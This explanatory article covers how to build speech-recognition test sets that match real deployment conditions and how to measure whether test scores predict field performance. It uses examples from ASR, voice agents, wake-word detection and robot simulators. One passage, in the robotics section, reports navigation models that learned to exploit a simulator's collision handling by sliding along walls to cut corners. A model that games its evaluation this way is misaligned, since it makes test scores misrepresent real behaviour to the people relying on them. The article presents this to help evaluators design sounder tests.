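# Matching speech and audio test data to the deployment environment, and whether it predicts field performance

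## What it means to match test data to the place of use

Automatic speech recognition converts speech into text. Dictation programs, captioning services and telephone menus depend on it, as do voice agents, which hold spoken conversations and act on what people say. Developers test these systems on recorded audio before release, as they do systems that verify a caller's identity by voice or detect particular sounds. Matching the test data means choosing or building that audio to resemble what the system will receive in use.

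Suppose a developer is testing a speech recogniser for a telephone line that gives bus times, a kind of service that researchers have tried with live callers. Volunteers read prepared sentences in a quiet room, and the recogniser gets almost every word right. Then people ring the line from the bus. The engine is running, the phone network removes the higher frequencies of their voices, and they say "um, the airport, no, sorry, the station" instead of the full sentences the volunteers read. They also speak louder and differently, as people do in noisy places (phoneticians call this Lombard speech). The quiet-room test doesn't measure how many errors these differences will cause.

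Error rates can differ greatly between kinds of speech. *Back to Basics* (Tay, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested seven widely used recognisers on English and found an average error rate of 4.1% on read sentences and 19.9% on recorded conversation. Gemini 3 Pro, the newest of the seven, had an error rate of 3.8% on clean read speech across four languages. Its rate was 52.7% on English utterances of under six words, and callers answering "Where to?" rarely use more words than that.

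The deployment environment consists of a system's real users, what they talk about, their surroundings, their devices and the channels that carry the sound. Field performance is how well the system works for those users after release. A matched test set is test data chosen or built to resemble the deployment environment in stated respects. Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to test or train a system and the data it receives later. *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (2026), a survey of bias in speech systems, calls the failures that can follow "deployment mismatch". It counts hardware among the causes, since a studio microphone, a smart speaker across the room and a budget phone each alter the sound differently.

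The qualification "in stated respects" matters because no test set matches everything. For *Voice of India* (2026), Bhogale, Dhir and colleagues collected unscripted two-person conversations from 36,691 speakers, many of whom used cheap smartphones with unstable connections. They sampled 139 regional clusters in proportion to population. The data therefore match region and device closely, but the speakers talked about assigned topics, and the researchers dropped segments that an automatic quality score rated low. A developer whose users call from noisy buses might well want some of those segments.

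### Word error rate

The usual score for a recogniser is word error rate (WER). A scoring program lines up the output with a transcript of what the speaker said and finds the smallest number of edits that separates them:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

S is the number of substitutions (a wrong word in place of the right one), D the number of deletions (words the recogniser missed), I the number of insertions (words nobody said) and N the number of words actually spoken.

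Suppose a caller asks "when does the next bus leave for the airport", which is nine words, and the recogniser writes "when does next bus leave for the report now". It dropped the first "the", turned "airport" into "report" and added "now". S, D and I are each 1, so the WER is 3/9, or about 33%.

Inserted words add to the error count but not to the number of reference words it is divided by, so WER can exceed 100%. Bhogale and colleagues measured a WER of 295.9% for GPT-4o mini Transcribe on Gujarati. They attribute such extreme scores more to failed language detection and invented text than to ordinary mishearing. Smaller increases in WER from invented text are easier to miss. In *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026), a study of live dictation, one deployment of the recogniser Whisper had a WER of 19.5% on Spanish, twice that of another deployment, because it invented two stock phrases.

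Word error rate (WER) counts all errors equally, but some matter more to the caller than others. A caller can still get the right answer if the recogniser misses "the", but not if it misses "airport". *How Might We Create Better Benchmarks for Speech Recognition?* (Aksënova, van Esch and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a voicemail transcriber with 3% WER that gets every phone number wrong. Almost anyone would prefer one with 3.5% WER that gets the numbers right. For a service such as the bus line, task completion, the share of calls in which the user got a correct result, may therefore be the better measure of field performance. The scoring rules also need to match the place of use, including whether "seven thirty" is an error when the transcript has "7:30".

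### Noise, rooms and telephones

Signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is speech power relative to noise power, in decibels:

SNR = 10 × log10(speech power / noise power)

At a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) of 0 dB, the speech and the noise are equally strong. At 10 dB the speech has ten times the power of the noise, at 20 dB it has a hundred times the power, and below 0 dB the noise is stronger. SNR is a crude summary of a listening environment. In *Matching laboratory and real-world listening environments with ecological momentary assessment improves prediction*, Jorgensen, Werner and colleagues (2026) tested human listeners against recordings of a church, a café, a dinner party and a food court. They chose these four partly because earlier work had found that people understand speech better in some of them than in others, even at the same SNR.

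Reverberation is sound that lingers in a room as it bounces off the walls and furniture. Engineers describe its length by RT60, the time the sound takes to fall by 60 dB, which is to a millionth of its energy. The room impulse response is a fuller description. It is the sound a microphone would record if a perfect click were made elsewhere in the room, with the click arriving first, then separate echoes, then a fading tail. A computer represents speech as a long run of tiny clicks of varying strength. An operation called convolution replaces each click with a copy of the room's response, scaled to the click's strength, and adds up the copies. This makes a dry studio recording sound as though the speaker had stood in that room. The response changes if the speaker or the microphone moves.

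With such tools a developer can make the quiet-room recordings sound more like calls. Tay and colleagues did this one condition at a time. Simulated reverberation raised the average English WER from 4.1% to 9.5% on read speech and from 19.9% to 31.9% on conversation. Landline coding raised it to 10.4% on read speech but only to 20.5% on conversation. A condition's effect on one kind of speech is evidently a poor guide to its effect on another. Mixing also can't reproduce every effect of a real environment. Aksënova and colleagues point out that adding noise to a finished recording leaves out the Lombard effect, since the speaker never heard the noise.

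### Training data and test data

Matching test audio to the place of use is separate from matching training audio to it. Large speech recognisers are now trained on hundreds of thousands of hours of audio taken from the web. A system trained on such a broad mixture may work well on a bus, even if the training audio wasn't chosen to resemble one. The test audio still has to resemble the sound on the bus, because the score is meant to measure how well the system works there.

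Researchers distinguished between suitable training data and suitable test data early, when recognisers handled only small vocabularies of isolated words. Mathan and Morin (1991), in *Speech field databases*, accepted that a system had to be trained on clean laboratory speech before it went into service. They objected to estimating recognition rates from that speech, because actual rates were much lower and a good part of what real users said to two French voice-response services was not in the vocabulary. Chigier and Spitz (1990), in *Are laboratory databases appropriate for training and testing telephone speech recognizers?*, trained a telephone recogniser on either laboratory speech or real callers' speech and tested it on both kinds. They worried that the standard practice of training and testing on different parts of one laboratory collection might significantly overestimate field performance.

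The statistics behind that worry are simple. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, list three conditions that together are enough for a test score to estimate a model's expected error. The test data must be independent of the model, they must be independent draws from one distribution, and there must be enough of them. Nothing in the list requires that distribution to be the deployment environment. The developer's total error in forecasting the field splits in two:

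field error − test score = (field error − expected error on test-like data) + (expected error on test-like data − test score)

More recordings shrink the second bracket but not the first. Recording ten thousand more volunteers in the quiet room would fix the quiet-room WER very precisely, but it would not reduce the uncertainty about callers on the bus. In its report AI 800-3, the US standards agency NIST makes a related distinction between accuracy on the questions in a benchmark (a standard public test) and accuracy on the wider set of similar questions. Neither figure covers questions unlike those in the benchmark.

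The independence condition fails more often than one might expect. VoxPopuli is a popular test set of European Parliament speeches. *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models* (Lebryk, Ayllon and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in the usual download, 40% of the test speakers also appear in the training portion.

### Why developers want a matched test

Developers use test scores to decide whether to release a system and to choose between systems. The release decision depends on the system's error rate, so a test that is ten points too optimistic is dangerous. Choosing between two systems requires only that the test put them in the right order. The risk is rank reversal, where the system that wins the test loses in the field. A test can be good enough for one of these decisions but not the other. Freiesleben and Zezulka cite a well-known case from image recognition, now several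 years old. When researchers collected a new ImageNet test set by the original procedure, models did about 11 to 14% worse on the new pictures, but their ranking stayed the same.

A developer may also want to find the conditions in which a system breaks down, which an average error rate doesn't show. Bhogale and colleagues report error rates from about 4% to 44% across districts. The WER of ElevenLabs Scribe rose from 15.3% on the quarter of their recordings with the best sound quality to 25.2% on the quarter with the worst.

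Official guidance points the same way. EPIC's *Framing the Risk Management Framework*, a digest of NIST's advice by a US privacy group, includes measuring AI systems before deployment "in conditions similar to expected scenarios" and documenting how the measurement setting differs from the deployment environment. (NIST is revising the framework, according to a notice on its own *Measure* page.)

The alternative to imitating the place of use is to test the system on real users. Thomas compared the two approaches in *The Prediction of Speech Recogniser Performance by the Use of Laboratory Experiments* (1987), and the comparison still holds up well. He thought field trials were "probably the more accurate", but expensive to run and complicated to control. Recorded databases were simpler to use once they existed, but they were perhaps less representative of the field and limited the investigator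 to the speech they contained. *Automatic Speech Recognition Over the DDD Telephone Network*, also from 1987, describes two large field trials in AT&T central offices in Reno, Nevada, and Hayward, California.

Thomas, who worked at the British firm Logica, proposed something between the two, a database that varied pitch, speaking rate, intensity, voice quality and other features of speech by controlled amounts. An experimenter could measure how sensitive a recogniser was to each feature and use the results to calculate how well it would perform in an office, on a telephone or in a fast jet. Thomas doubted that any single figure could describe a recogniser. He did not expect laboratory tests to replace field trials for many applications, only to guide people towards suitable recognisers. The paper reports no check of the method's forecasts against field performance.

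Such checks are still difficult, partly because field performance is hard to observe. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), writing for NIST, say that best practices and validated methods for monitoring AI systems after deployment are at an early stage.

### Realism and predictive validity

Realism and predictive validity are separate properties of a test that are easily confused. Realism is how closely the test data resemble field data, to a listener or by some statistical measure. Predictive validity is how well test scores forecast field performance across systems, conditions or releases. One measure of predictive validity is the correlation between rank inside the test and rank outside it, which *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) proposes as the criterion for ranking AI agents. In hearing research, Goverts, Best and colleagues (2025) make the same distinction in *Acoustic Realism of Clinical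 Speech-in-Noise Testing*. They object that the popular term "ecological validity" merges realism with "external validity", the correspondence between test results and performance in natural situations.

A developer can judge how realistic test data is by listening to it, but establishing its predictive validity requires results from outside the test. Improving the data does not replace those results. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) likewise argues that better annotation of common-sense tests for language models does not by itself establish that scores relate to anything outside the tests.

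Test speech that more closely imitates the real speakers does not always predict recognisers' performance better. *Synthetic Twins* (Tuncer, Türkel and colleagues, 2026) compared recognisers' performance on 507 real Turkish recordings and on synthesised readings of the same sentences. A stock voice from the synthesiser Chatterbox, which imitated none of the speakers, ranked six recognisers in exactly the same order as the real recordings did. For estimating real WER, it was as useful as 56 randomly drawn real recordings. Another synthesiser, VoxCPM2, produced the closest imitations of the speakers by an automatic measure of voice similarity. These clones were far too easy to recognise, with a WER 10.2 points below that of the real recordings, and the whole set was only as useful for estimating real WER as 3 real recordings.

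These results do not make a case for artificial voices. On a second Turkish collection, the stock voice no longer reproduced the order perfectly and was only as informative as 8 recordings. The clones gave the study's best indication of which sentences were hard, but not of how hard they were. The study also used real recordings to represent the field throughout, with no live users. Artificial speech can also mislead badly. Tay and colleagues found that Whisper Large V3 had an error rate of 3.7% on synthetic child speech and 21.7% on real children's speech.

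Even scores on real recordings can predict field performance poorly. The official VoxPopuli transcripts contain mistakes, such as "Mr. President" where the speaker said "Thank you Mr. President". Lebryk and colleagues found that the highest-scoring open models tend to reproduce these mistakes even though the audio contradicts them, and do so much less with unfamiliar speakers. Part of their score therefore measures familiarity with the test.

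Jorgensen and colleagues had 51 young adults repeat sentences in simulated settings such as a café and a church, then spend a week rating how well they understood people in daily life. Laboratory scores predicted the ratings when the background noise in the two settings was of the same type, but had essentially no predictive power when it differed. Even with the matching taken into account, the laboratory measures explained just 1.1% of the variation in the ratings.

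## How to measure whether a test predicts field performance

Suppose the developer of the bus-times line scores three recognisers on two test sets, P and Q, and later measures their WER on real calls. The numbers here are invented.

| Recogniser | Real calls | Test P | Test Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current release | 20% | 10% | 18% |
| Next release | 16% | 8% | 18.5% |
| Rival product | 17% | 8.5% | 17% |

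A developer might want a test to predict the level of error in the field, the order of the systems, the size of an improvement, or just whether the next release will be better or worse than the current one. Test P badly underestimates the level, because every recogniser makes twice as many errors on real calls. It still puts the three recognisers in the right order, and it correctly predicts that the next release will make a fifth fewer errors. Test Q's average is within 0.2 points of the field average, but it ranks the recognisers wrongly. A developer who relied on it would cancel the next release, which is the best of the three, and buy the rival product.

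A test can also predict the direction of a change correctly but not its size. *AB/BA analysis* (Petegrosso, Baderdinni and colleagues, 2022) describes a new Amazon model for detecting a voice assistant's wake word. On the usual test set, it detected 3% more of the real wake words than the old model, at the same rate of false alarms. Among customers, the gain was 16%.

Small gains on a test panel may not carry over to other speakers at all. *Fine-Tuning a Transducer for Impaired Speech* (2026) tested many changes to a recogniser on a panel of 41 speakers. Many of the measured gains were smaller than the uncertainty from testing so few speakers, and those gains rarely held up on other people.

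### Measures of agreement

For the level of error, the simplest measure is the signed error, averaged over the n systems:

mean signed error = Σ(test − field) / n

The average signed error is −8.8 points for test P and +0.2 for test Q. Test Q's average is close to zero only because its errors of −2, +2.5 and 0 points nearly cancel. If the signs are ignored, its average error is 1.5 points. Robotics papers such as *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (2025) call the signed average "mean bias error" and apply it to success rates. A positive value there means the test was too easy, whereas with WER a negative value does.

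When field errors grow in proportion to test errors, a ratio describes the relationship better. Field WER is 2.0 times test P's figure for all three recognisers, so doubling the test scores would predict it perfectly. *Fine-Tuning a Transducer for Impaired Speech* reports that the error on a competition's test set was 1.29 times the error on the panel the developers had used to choose between models, partly because a small panel contains few of the hardest speakers. A developer can correct for such a ratio only if it stays about the same from one release to the next.

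Pearson's correlation coefficient measures how closely test and field scores follow a straight line. With x for the test scores, y for the field scores and x̄ and ȳ for their averages:

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √(Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²)

It runs from −1 to 1 and ignores the level entirely. Test P has a perfect r of 1, and test Q has −0.05. Spearman's rank correlation, written ρ, uses only the order. If d is the difference between a system's rank in the test and its rank in the field, and no systems tie, then

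ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Test Q's ρ is −0.5. A simpler measure is the share of pairs of systems that a test ranks in the wrong order. Three systems make three pairs, and test Q reverses two of them.

Counting reversals gives a swap between two nearly equal systems the same weight as a swap between two that perform very differently. *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (2024) therefore introduced the mean maximum rank violation. For each system, this metric takes the largest gap in real performance among the reversed pairs that include it, then averages those gaps over all systems. For test Q the gaps are 4, 4 and 1 points, so the average is 3.

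*Benchmarking Speaker Embedders in the Sub-Second Regime for Real-Time Voice AI Agents* (Gautam, 2026) compared five models that decide, from under a second of speech, whether the caller or someone in the background is talking. The benchmark used 400 real calls with a second person's speech inserted into the silences. Gautam then scored the models on live traffic by equal error rate (EER), the error rate at the threshold where false alarms and misses are equally frequent. Taking the best variant of each model, five of the ten pairs ranked in the opposite order on live traffic. Three of those reversals hardly matter, because the models were within 0.8 points of each other on live traffic. But ECAPA-TDNN had an EER of 29.8% on the benchmark and 51.3% live, which is no better than chance. The mean maximum rank violation works out at 9.6 points with ECAPA-TDNN and 0.5 points without it.

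### Few systems, or similar ones

A correlation over a handful of systems is very uncertain. The usual way to put an interval on it, due to the statistician Ronald Fisher, converts r to

z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

which has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3). For r = 0.8 over 10 systems, z is 1.10 and its standard error 0.38. Going 1.96 standard errors either way and converting back gives a 95% interval of about 0.34 to 0.95. The test might be excellent or nearly useless for choosing a system. With 5 systems the interval runs from −0.28 to 0.99, and with 30 from 0.62 to 0.90. Even these figures are probably too narrow for speech recognisers, since the calculation treats the systems as independent draws and many recognisers share training data or a base model.

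Correlation also depends on which systems one compares. Suppose a test's forecasts of field WER have a typical error of 3 points. If the forecasts for a varied group of recognisers have a standard deviation of 6 points, the correlation is 6/√(6² + 3²), or 0.89. If the developer compares only the best few, whose forecasts have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the correlation drops to 1.5/√(1.5² + 3²), or 0.45, even though the typical error is still 3 points.

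The reverse is more misleading, because one very poor system can make a test look highly predictive. Without ECAPA-TDNN, the correlation between benchmark and live traffic in Gautam's comparison is above 0.99 over the remaining four models, almost entirely because SpeakerNet was close to chance in both places. The benchmark ranked the other three, the models anyone would consider using, in exactly the reverse of their order on live traffic. A developer choosing between good systems should calculate the correlation among good systems, even though the interval will be wider.

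Noise in the scores lowers correlation too. *RoboWorld* (2026), a learned simulator for testing robots, correlated better with real results after the number of trials per robot controller increased, even though neither the simulator nor the controllers had changed. A weak correlation can therefore result from poor measurement of field performance.

### Measuring the field side

A developer can measure a new system's field performance by running it silently, recording its output on live input while users still get the old system's answers. Medical researchers call this a silent trial. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* defines it as prospective testing in the intended setting without affecting patient care. Adelaide University (2026), in *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*, says its researchers' review found huge variation in how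 people conduct such trials and what they measure.

A silent run includes the software around the model, which offline tests often leave out. *TamilEOT* (2026) gives an example with a model that judges whether a Tamil speaker on the telephone has finished talking. The same labelled clips gave 86.1% accuracy when cut in advance and 83.5% when replayed through the live pipeline. The live speech detector typically closed 90 milliseconds later than the prepared clips did, so the model received more silence than in training. (On 461 clips the drop was not statistically significant, with p = 0.09.)

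A silent run can't capture how people react to the new system. If the new recogniser transcribes "airport" as "report" during a silent run, the caller never gets the wrong answer, so they don't try again more slowly. Replaying old conversations through a new model has the same weakness. According to *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems*, silent deployment can establish a model's accuracy at a particular site and how many alerts it would raise, but whether the model improves outcomes is a causal question, best answered by randomisation where feasible.

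A randomised comparison assigns users to systems at random. This captures their reactions, but it exposes some of them to a release that may be worse, and it can require a lot of traffic. *Mondegreen* (2021), a Google experiment, tested a program that corrected misheard voice searches. The program changed only 1.76% of queries. On those, clicks rose by 4.7% (interval −0.6% to 10.2%), and a measure of longer engagement with the results rose by 9.5% (interval 2.8% to 16.5%). Even on one of Google's largest voice search systems, the increase in clicks could have been due to chance. Clicks are also only an indirect measure of whether people found what they wanted.

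Hand-labelling a sample of live recordings measures the error rate directly. Annotators can label only a fraction of the traffic, so Gautam weighted the labelled utterances to match the proportions in production. But weighting cannot make up for recordings that were never saved, which is why Amazon's test set understated the improvement in wake-word detection. To protect privacy, the device saves audio only when its current model detects the wake word. The test set therefore contained few of the wake words that older models had missed, where a better model could improve most.

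Petegrosso and colleagues got round this by giving the old model, A, and the new model, B, to randomly chosen groups of customers at the same time. They then ran each model on the recordings the other had collected. Among genuine wake words,

recall of B / recall of A = (share of A's recordings that B accepts) / (share of B's recordings that A accepts)

The formula works because both shares have the same numerator, the wake words that both models would accept. If B accepts 90% of A's genuine recordings and A accepts 80% of B's, B's recall is 1.125 times A's. The formula gives only this ratio, not either model's absolute recall, because neither group's recordings include wake words that both models miss.

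### Choosing the outcome

Even a perfect forecast of field WER may not predict whether the system is useful. A well-known demonstration is *Automatic Human Utility Evaluation of ASR Systems* (Favre, Cheung and colleagues, 2013), in which people played a newly hired executive catching up on recorded design meetings. Each participant had 25 minutes per meeting to find the decisions and the arguments for and against them, using the video and a clickable summary made of transcribed sentences. The summary came from a human transcript for one meeting and from different recognisers for two others. The study used four recognisers, with average WERs from 26.8% to 49.2%. Participants earned points for the decisions and arguments they found and lost points for reporting decisions nobody had made.

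Across the 98 participants in the analysis, the correlation between a meeting's WER and the average score was 0.017, essentially zero. This doesn't show that errors are harmless, because participants could listen to the recording when the text made no sense, and some were better at the job than others. When the researchers trained a program to predict which decisions people would find, the most useful inputs were the identities of the participant, the meeting and the decision. They also cite an earlier study of dialogue systems in which WER was highly correlated with task completion but had little effect on users' satisfaction as long as it stayed under 35%.

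*WER is Unaware* (Ellis, Joselowitz and colleagues, 2025) helps to explain the conflict. Two clinicians rated how far 298 recognition errors in patients' speech would have changed their understanding of the patient. Some of the speech came from live calls after cataract surgery and the rest from mock consultations. WER correlated poorly with the ratings. One misheard word can turn "bleeding" into "no bleeding". But the sample left out perfectly transcribed utterances, and including them would probably have raised the correlation. The study also did not test whether the recogniser with the lower WER is the safer of two.

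WER can be poor at identifying harmful errors and still rank recognisers correctly. Wang, Su and Xiong (2026), in *When Does an ASR Error Matter?*, changed single words in requests to a voice agent and checked whether it still issued the correct command to other software. Changing a number cut accuracy by 21.9 points and changing a negation cut it by 25.7, while changing an unimportant word cut it by 1.4 to 2.9. With three real recognisers, whose WERs were 6.3%, 7.2% and 8.1%, the agent's accuracy was 74.9%, 73.2% and 71.9% respectively. Three recognisers are very few, and the test speech was synthetic. Still, WER should rank recognisers well if they make roughly the same mixture of errors.

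Language models have also weakened the link between WER and task success, because they can often work out what a garbled transcript meant. In *RealWebAssist* (2025), a test of agents that carry out spoken requests on websites, added noise raised WER from 1.4% to 28.1% but lowered task success by only 1.9%. In *Say It or Grab It?* (2026), which covers spoken commands in mixed reality, the recogniser transcribed only 49.1% of utterances perfectly, but a language model extracted the correct aim from 96.0% of the commands it was confident about, excluding those that needed clarification. But a language model can't reconstruct a booking code it never received. Across the voice agents in *EVA-Bench* (2026) that transcribe speech before acting on it, accuracy on key items such as names and codes correlated at 0.93 with task completion. If the bus line's developer can't measure task completion, the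 WER on destinations and times is probably the next best thing to forecast.

### Simulators and real robots

Robotics has the clearest examples of the whole measurement, because researchers can run the same controller in a simulator and on a physical robot from the same starting point. Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019), in *Sim2Real Predictivity*, built three obstacle courses out of cardboard boxes in a laboratory room and scanned each into a simulator. They tested nine navigation models three times on each of five routes per course, both in the simulator and on the physical robot. Half of the 810 runs were on the physical robot, and these took 40.5 hours.

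With the settings of a public competition, the correlation between simulated and real success rates was 0.18. Nearly every model succeeded almost every time in the simulator, while real success rates varied widely. A score that also rewarded short routes had a higher correlation, 0.603, but ranked 9 of the 36 pairs of models in the opposite order from their real performance. The researchers found that the models had learned to exploit how the simulator handled collisions. A real robot stops when it hits a wall, but the simulated robot slid along it, which let the models cut corners.

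Turning sliding off raised the correlations to 0.844 for success and 0.875 for the route-based score, and reduced the reversals to 5. It also lowered the average route-based score in the simulator from 0.67 to 0.52, compared with 0.57 in reality, so the test went from too easy to slightly too hard.

With nine models, the 95% interval is about −0.55 to 0.75 for the correlation of 0.18, and 0.41 to 0.97 for the correlation of 0.844. Kadian and colleagues also tried 22 combinations of settings and kept the one with the highest correlation on the same models in the same room, which inflates the result. They ran the "field" tests in a laboratory. The most instructive finding may be that the best setting had no noise in the robot's movements, although real robots never move exactly as commanded. Adding a noise model that other researchers had derived from measurements of robots made the simulator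 less predictive. Kadian and colleagues argue that one should judge a simulator mainly by how well it predicts, and only secondarily by how real it looks.

The robots and models have changed since, and some recent correlations are much higher. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.96 for picking up objects, based on a comparison with results from 752 real tasks, and *RoboWorld* reports 0.989 across eight controllers. But *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compared three simulators with 1,115 real trials of five controllers and found average rank correlations of only 0.40, 0.58 and 0.70. In one of the simulators, VLA-Arena, the rank correlation was 1.0 when the researchers reworded the instructions and 0.0 when they changed the lighting and image quality. With only five controllers, swapping two neighbours in the ranking is enough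 to change the correlation by 0.1. The simulator with the highest average correlation was also the only one in which the kinds of change that reduced performance most were the same as in reality. Speech developers could likewise check whether noise, accents and bad connections rank in the same order of difficulty in the test as on real calls.

A simulator can also predict one outcome but not another. *MANIGUARD* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested three robot controllers on household tasks, in four matched settings with 30 trials each. Simulated and real rates of completing the task safely had a correlation of 0.88, and the simulated rates ranked the controllers correctly in every setting. For the rate of safety violations, such as knocking something over, the correlation was only 0.09, even though the same kinds of accident happened in the simulator and on the real robot.

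## Describing the deployment environment and sampling recordings from it

To match test calls to real ones, the developer of the bus-times line has to list what varies between real calls, measure how common each variation is, draw a sample of recordings, have people transcribe them, and check the result against the service.

Developers can get all of this from the traffic of a line that is already running, but for a new service they have to guess. For *NIM4-ASR* (2026), a recogniser tested partly on speech in cars, the developers wrote utterances based on real driving situations and had crowd workers record them. Artificial Analysis' *AA-WER v2.0* (2026), a benchmark for recognisers, takes half its score from 469 scripted prompts that people read aloud on their own devices. About 47% of the recordings came from a laptop's built-in microphone and 19% from a phone, and roughly 70% came from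 quiet rooms. Those proportions may suit voice agents in general, but they would be badly wrong for a service used by people calling from buses.

### What varies between calls

| Factor | How to measure it in a live service |
|---|---|
| Talkers | Ask a sample of callers about their accent, or have listeners label it. Work out speaking rate from time-stamped transcripts. |
| What they say | Count the words in each turn and how often callers make each request. |
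| Noise | Compare the sound level while the caller speaks with the level in the pauses. Have a listener note what the noise is. |
| Distance and reverberation | Log whether the phone is on speaker, if the app reports it. Estimate RT60 from how fast the sound dies away after a word. |
| Microphone and device | Read the phone model and headset type from the app. An ordinary phone call reveals neither. |
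| Compression and packet loss | Take the codec (the compression method) from the call log. Internet calls number their packets of sound, so count the gaps. |
| Input the system was never meant to handle | Label everything the microphone picked up, including what the system ignored. |

The length of what people say can differ between test and field as much as noise and telephone lines do, though developers tend to think of those first. Michael, Ellis and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Voice Matter?*, studied a voice agent that makes follow-up calls to eye patients. Across more than 2,000 calls, 59% of the patients' turns were one or two words long, compared with 13% of turns in IEMOCAP, the collection of acted speech that researchers usually use to test emotion detectors.

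Language models were about eight points less accurate at detecting frustration on the real calls than on the acted speech, even after the researchers picked acted turns of similar length. Putting the acted recordings through simulated telephone coding lowered one model's accuracy from 83.3% to 82.2% and raised another's from 80.0% to 83.3%. The telephone line therefore did not explain the gap, and a developer would have gained almost nothing by matching only the telephone channel.

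Hearing researchers have made many of the measurements of everyday noise. *The Acoustic Environments in Which Older Adults Wear Their Hearing Aids* reports a study in which 20 hearing-aid wearers recorded their daily lives with head-worn microphones. Slightly over half of the 349 situations analysed involved conversation. A later analysis of the same recordings put the SNR in moderate noise at 8 to 12 dB. *Listening efficiency in adult cochlear-implant users compared with normally-hearing controls* used such field measurements to choose its test conditions, and took 4 dB as typical of noisy places where people listen to speech. Most of the people whose surroundings were measured had some hearing loss, and many were old, so these figures are only a starting point for a bus line.

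Automatic estimates of SNR are least reliable on the worst recordings. In a field trial of hearing aids, *Reasons for ceiling ratings in real-life evaluations of hearing aids* found that under 10% of situations with speech had an SNR that people rated poorly in the laboratory. It calls this a lower estimate, because the software may classify a situation as noise or music when the noise is louder than the speech. An automatic survey of bus calls could undercount the noisiest calls in the same way.

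A description of the deployment environment needs to include the kind of noise as well as its level. *VAmoS Part Deux* (2026) tested voice agents on simulated calls. The agents completed 38.7% of tasks with no background noise and 41.4% when the caller was on a noisy street, but only 27.4% when people were chatting in a café and 8.6% when a television was on. Some agents responded to the television as if it were the caller. The test setup left some noise-reduction features off, which may have made this worse. Jorgensen and colleagues found that their human listeners needed an SNR 6.7 dB higher in the hardest background than in the easiest. At a minimum, the bus line's log should record whether anyone else is talking.

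### Input the system was never meant to handle

The classic evidence on unexpected input comes from France. Mathan and Morin collected close to 26,000 speech tokens (single stretches of sound that the system tried to recognise) from real users of two telephone services. *Field Test Evaluations and Optimization of Speaker Independent Speech Recognition*, by Gagnoulet and Sorin of the same laboratory, breaks down the input to two services the laboratory ran. One of them, Mairievox, gave out local information around the town of Lannion and recognised 21 words. In 1990 the laboratory recorded and labelled about 4,600 inputs from 340 calls. Only 55.5% were words the caller was allowed to say at that point, while 17.8% were other speech and 26.7% were noise.

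Mairievox correctly rejected 82% of the invalid input and acted on the other 18%, which was about 8% of everything it received. A test set made only of valid commands can't reveal any of those errors. The second service, which read out horoscopes, received a higher share of valid input (73% of 6,446 tokens). Callers also said some words far more often than others, whereas the volunteers in the laboratory's recordings had said each word equally often.

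These systems are long obsolete, but newer ones still receive invalid input. In *Reject or Not?*, Men, Hu and colleagues (2025) labelled 11,913 requests from the logs of Midea, a Chinese appliance maker. The assistant should have rejected 595 of them, or 5%. This share is much lower than in France, but the two are hard to compare because Midea's logs contain text from a speech recogniser, and a slammed door that produced no words may not appear in them. The share of invalid input evidently depends on the service and on where in the system it is counted, so the bus line's developer has to count it afresh.

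### Uniform samples and samples by stratum

A sample needs a list to draw from, called a sampling frame. Bestvater, Chapekis and colleagues (2026) describe theirs in unusual detail in *A large-scale corpus of religious radio broadcast transcripts from webstream recordings*, although they sampled broadcasts, not users. They began with 3,904 English-language religious stations in the United States. Only 2,083 had a web stream they could record, and because many stations share a feed, these stations used only 785 different streams. Throughout July 2025, they recorded 15-minute pieces of every stream in rotation, day and night. They captured and kept 96.2% of the planned recordings, and most of the failures came from a few unreliable streams.

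Each stream received about the same recording time, so a feed carried by dozens of stations counted no more than a feed carried by one. The developer of the bus line must similarly choose between sampling calls and sampling callers. If a few commuters ring twice a day, they will make up a larger share of a uniform sample of calls than of a uniform sample of callers. Either method is valid, but a developer who wants to forecast the share of calls that succeed should sample calls.

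In a uniform sample every call has the same chance of selection, so the average score estimates the average over all traffic without any correction. But the sample will contain few calls of rare kinds. Men and colleagues' logs have a realistic mix of requests, but the user was talking to someone else in only 30 of nearly 12,000. If an assistant correctly ignored half of those 30, the 95% margin of error on that rate would be about ±18 percentage points.

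Sampling by stratum means dividing the traffic into kinds, or strata, and drawing a chosen number of recordings from each. *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (2026) used the language model Gemini to sort online videos into 23 accents and took 10 clips of each. This guarantees some evidence on every accent, but 10 clips is very little, and any sorting mistakes carry over into the results. The plain average over the 230 clips does not describe any real population, because it counts the rarest accent as heavily as the most common one. To get the average for the service, the developer has to weight each stratum by its share of traffic.

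Michael and colleagues' samples show how far a chosen mix of turns can be from a natural one. They used low satisfaction ratings and complaints about talking to a machine to find calls likely to contain frustration. In the first six calls, they balanced the labelled turns so that exactly half were frustrated. In 24 further calls, they kept every turn they could label, and 11.5% were frustrated. They warn that their rates reflect their sampling, not how common frustration is in the service.

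A developer can sort recordings into strata with little effort before anyone transcribes them. Bestvater and colleagues automatically flagged clips for problems such as faint speech, a distorted signal or long silences. Of the clips they later checked by hand, 18.9% had been flagged. WER was 7.3% on the flagged clips and 4.65% on the rest. For the bus line, a reasonable compromise would be a uniform sample large enough to give the overall average, plus extra recordings from the strata the developer worries about.

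### Counting speakers, not utterances

Utterances from one speaker are not independent. If a caller's accent, phone or background noise (on a bus, for example) causes recognition errors in one utterance, it will probably cause errors in the caller's other utterances too. A developer therefore learns much less about the service from a hundred utterances by one caller than from one utterance by each of a hundred callers.

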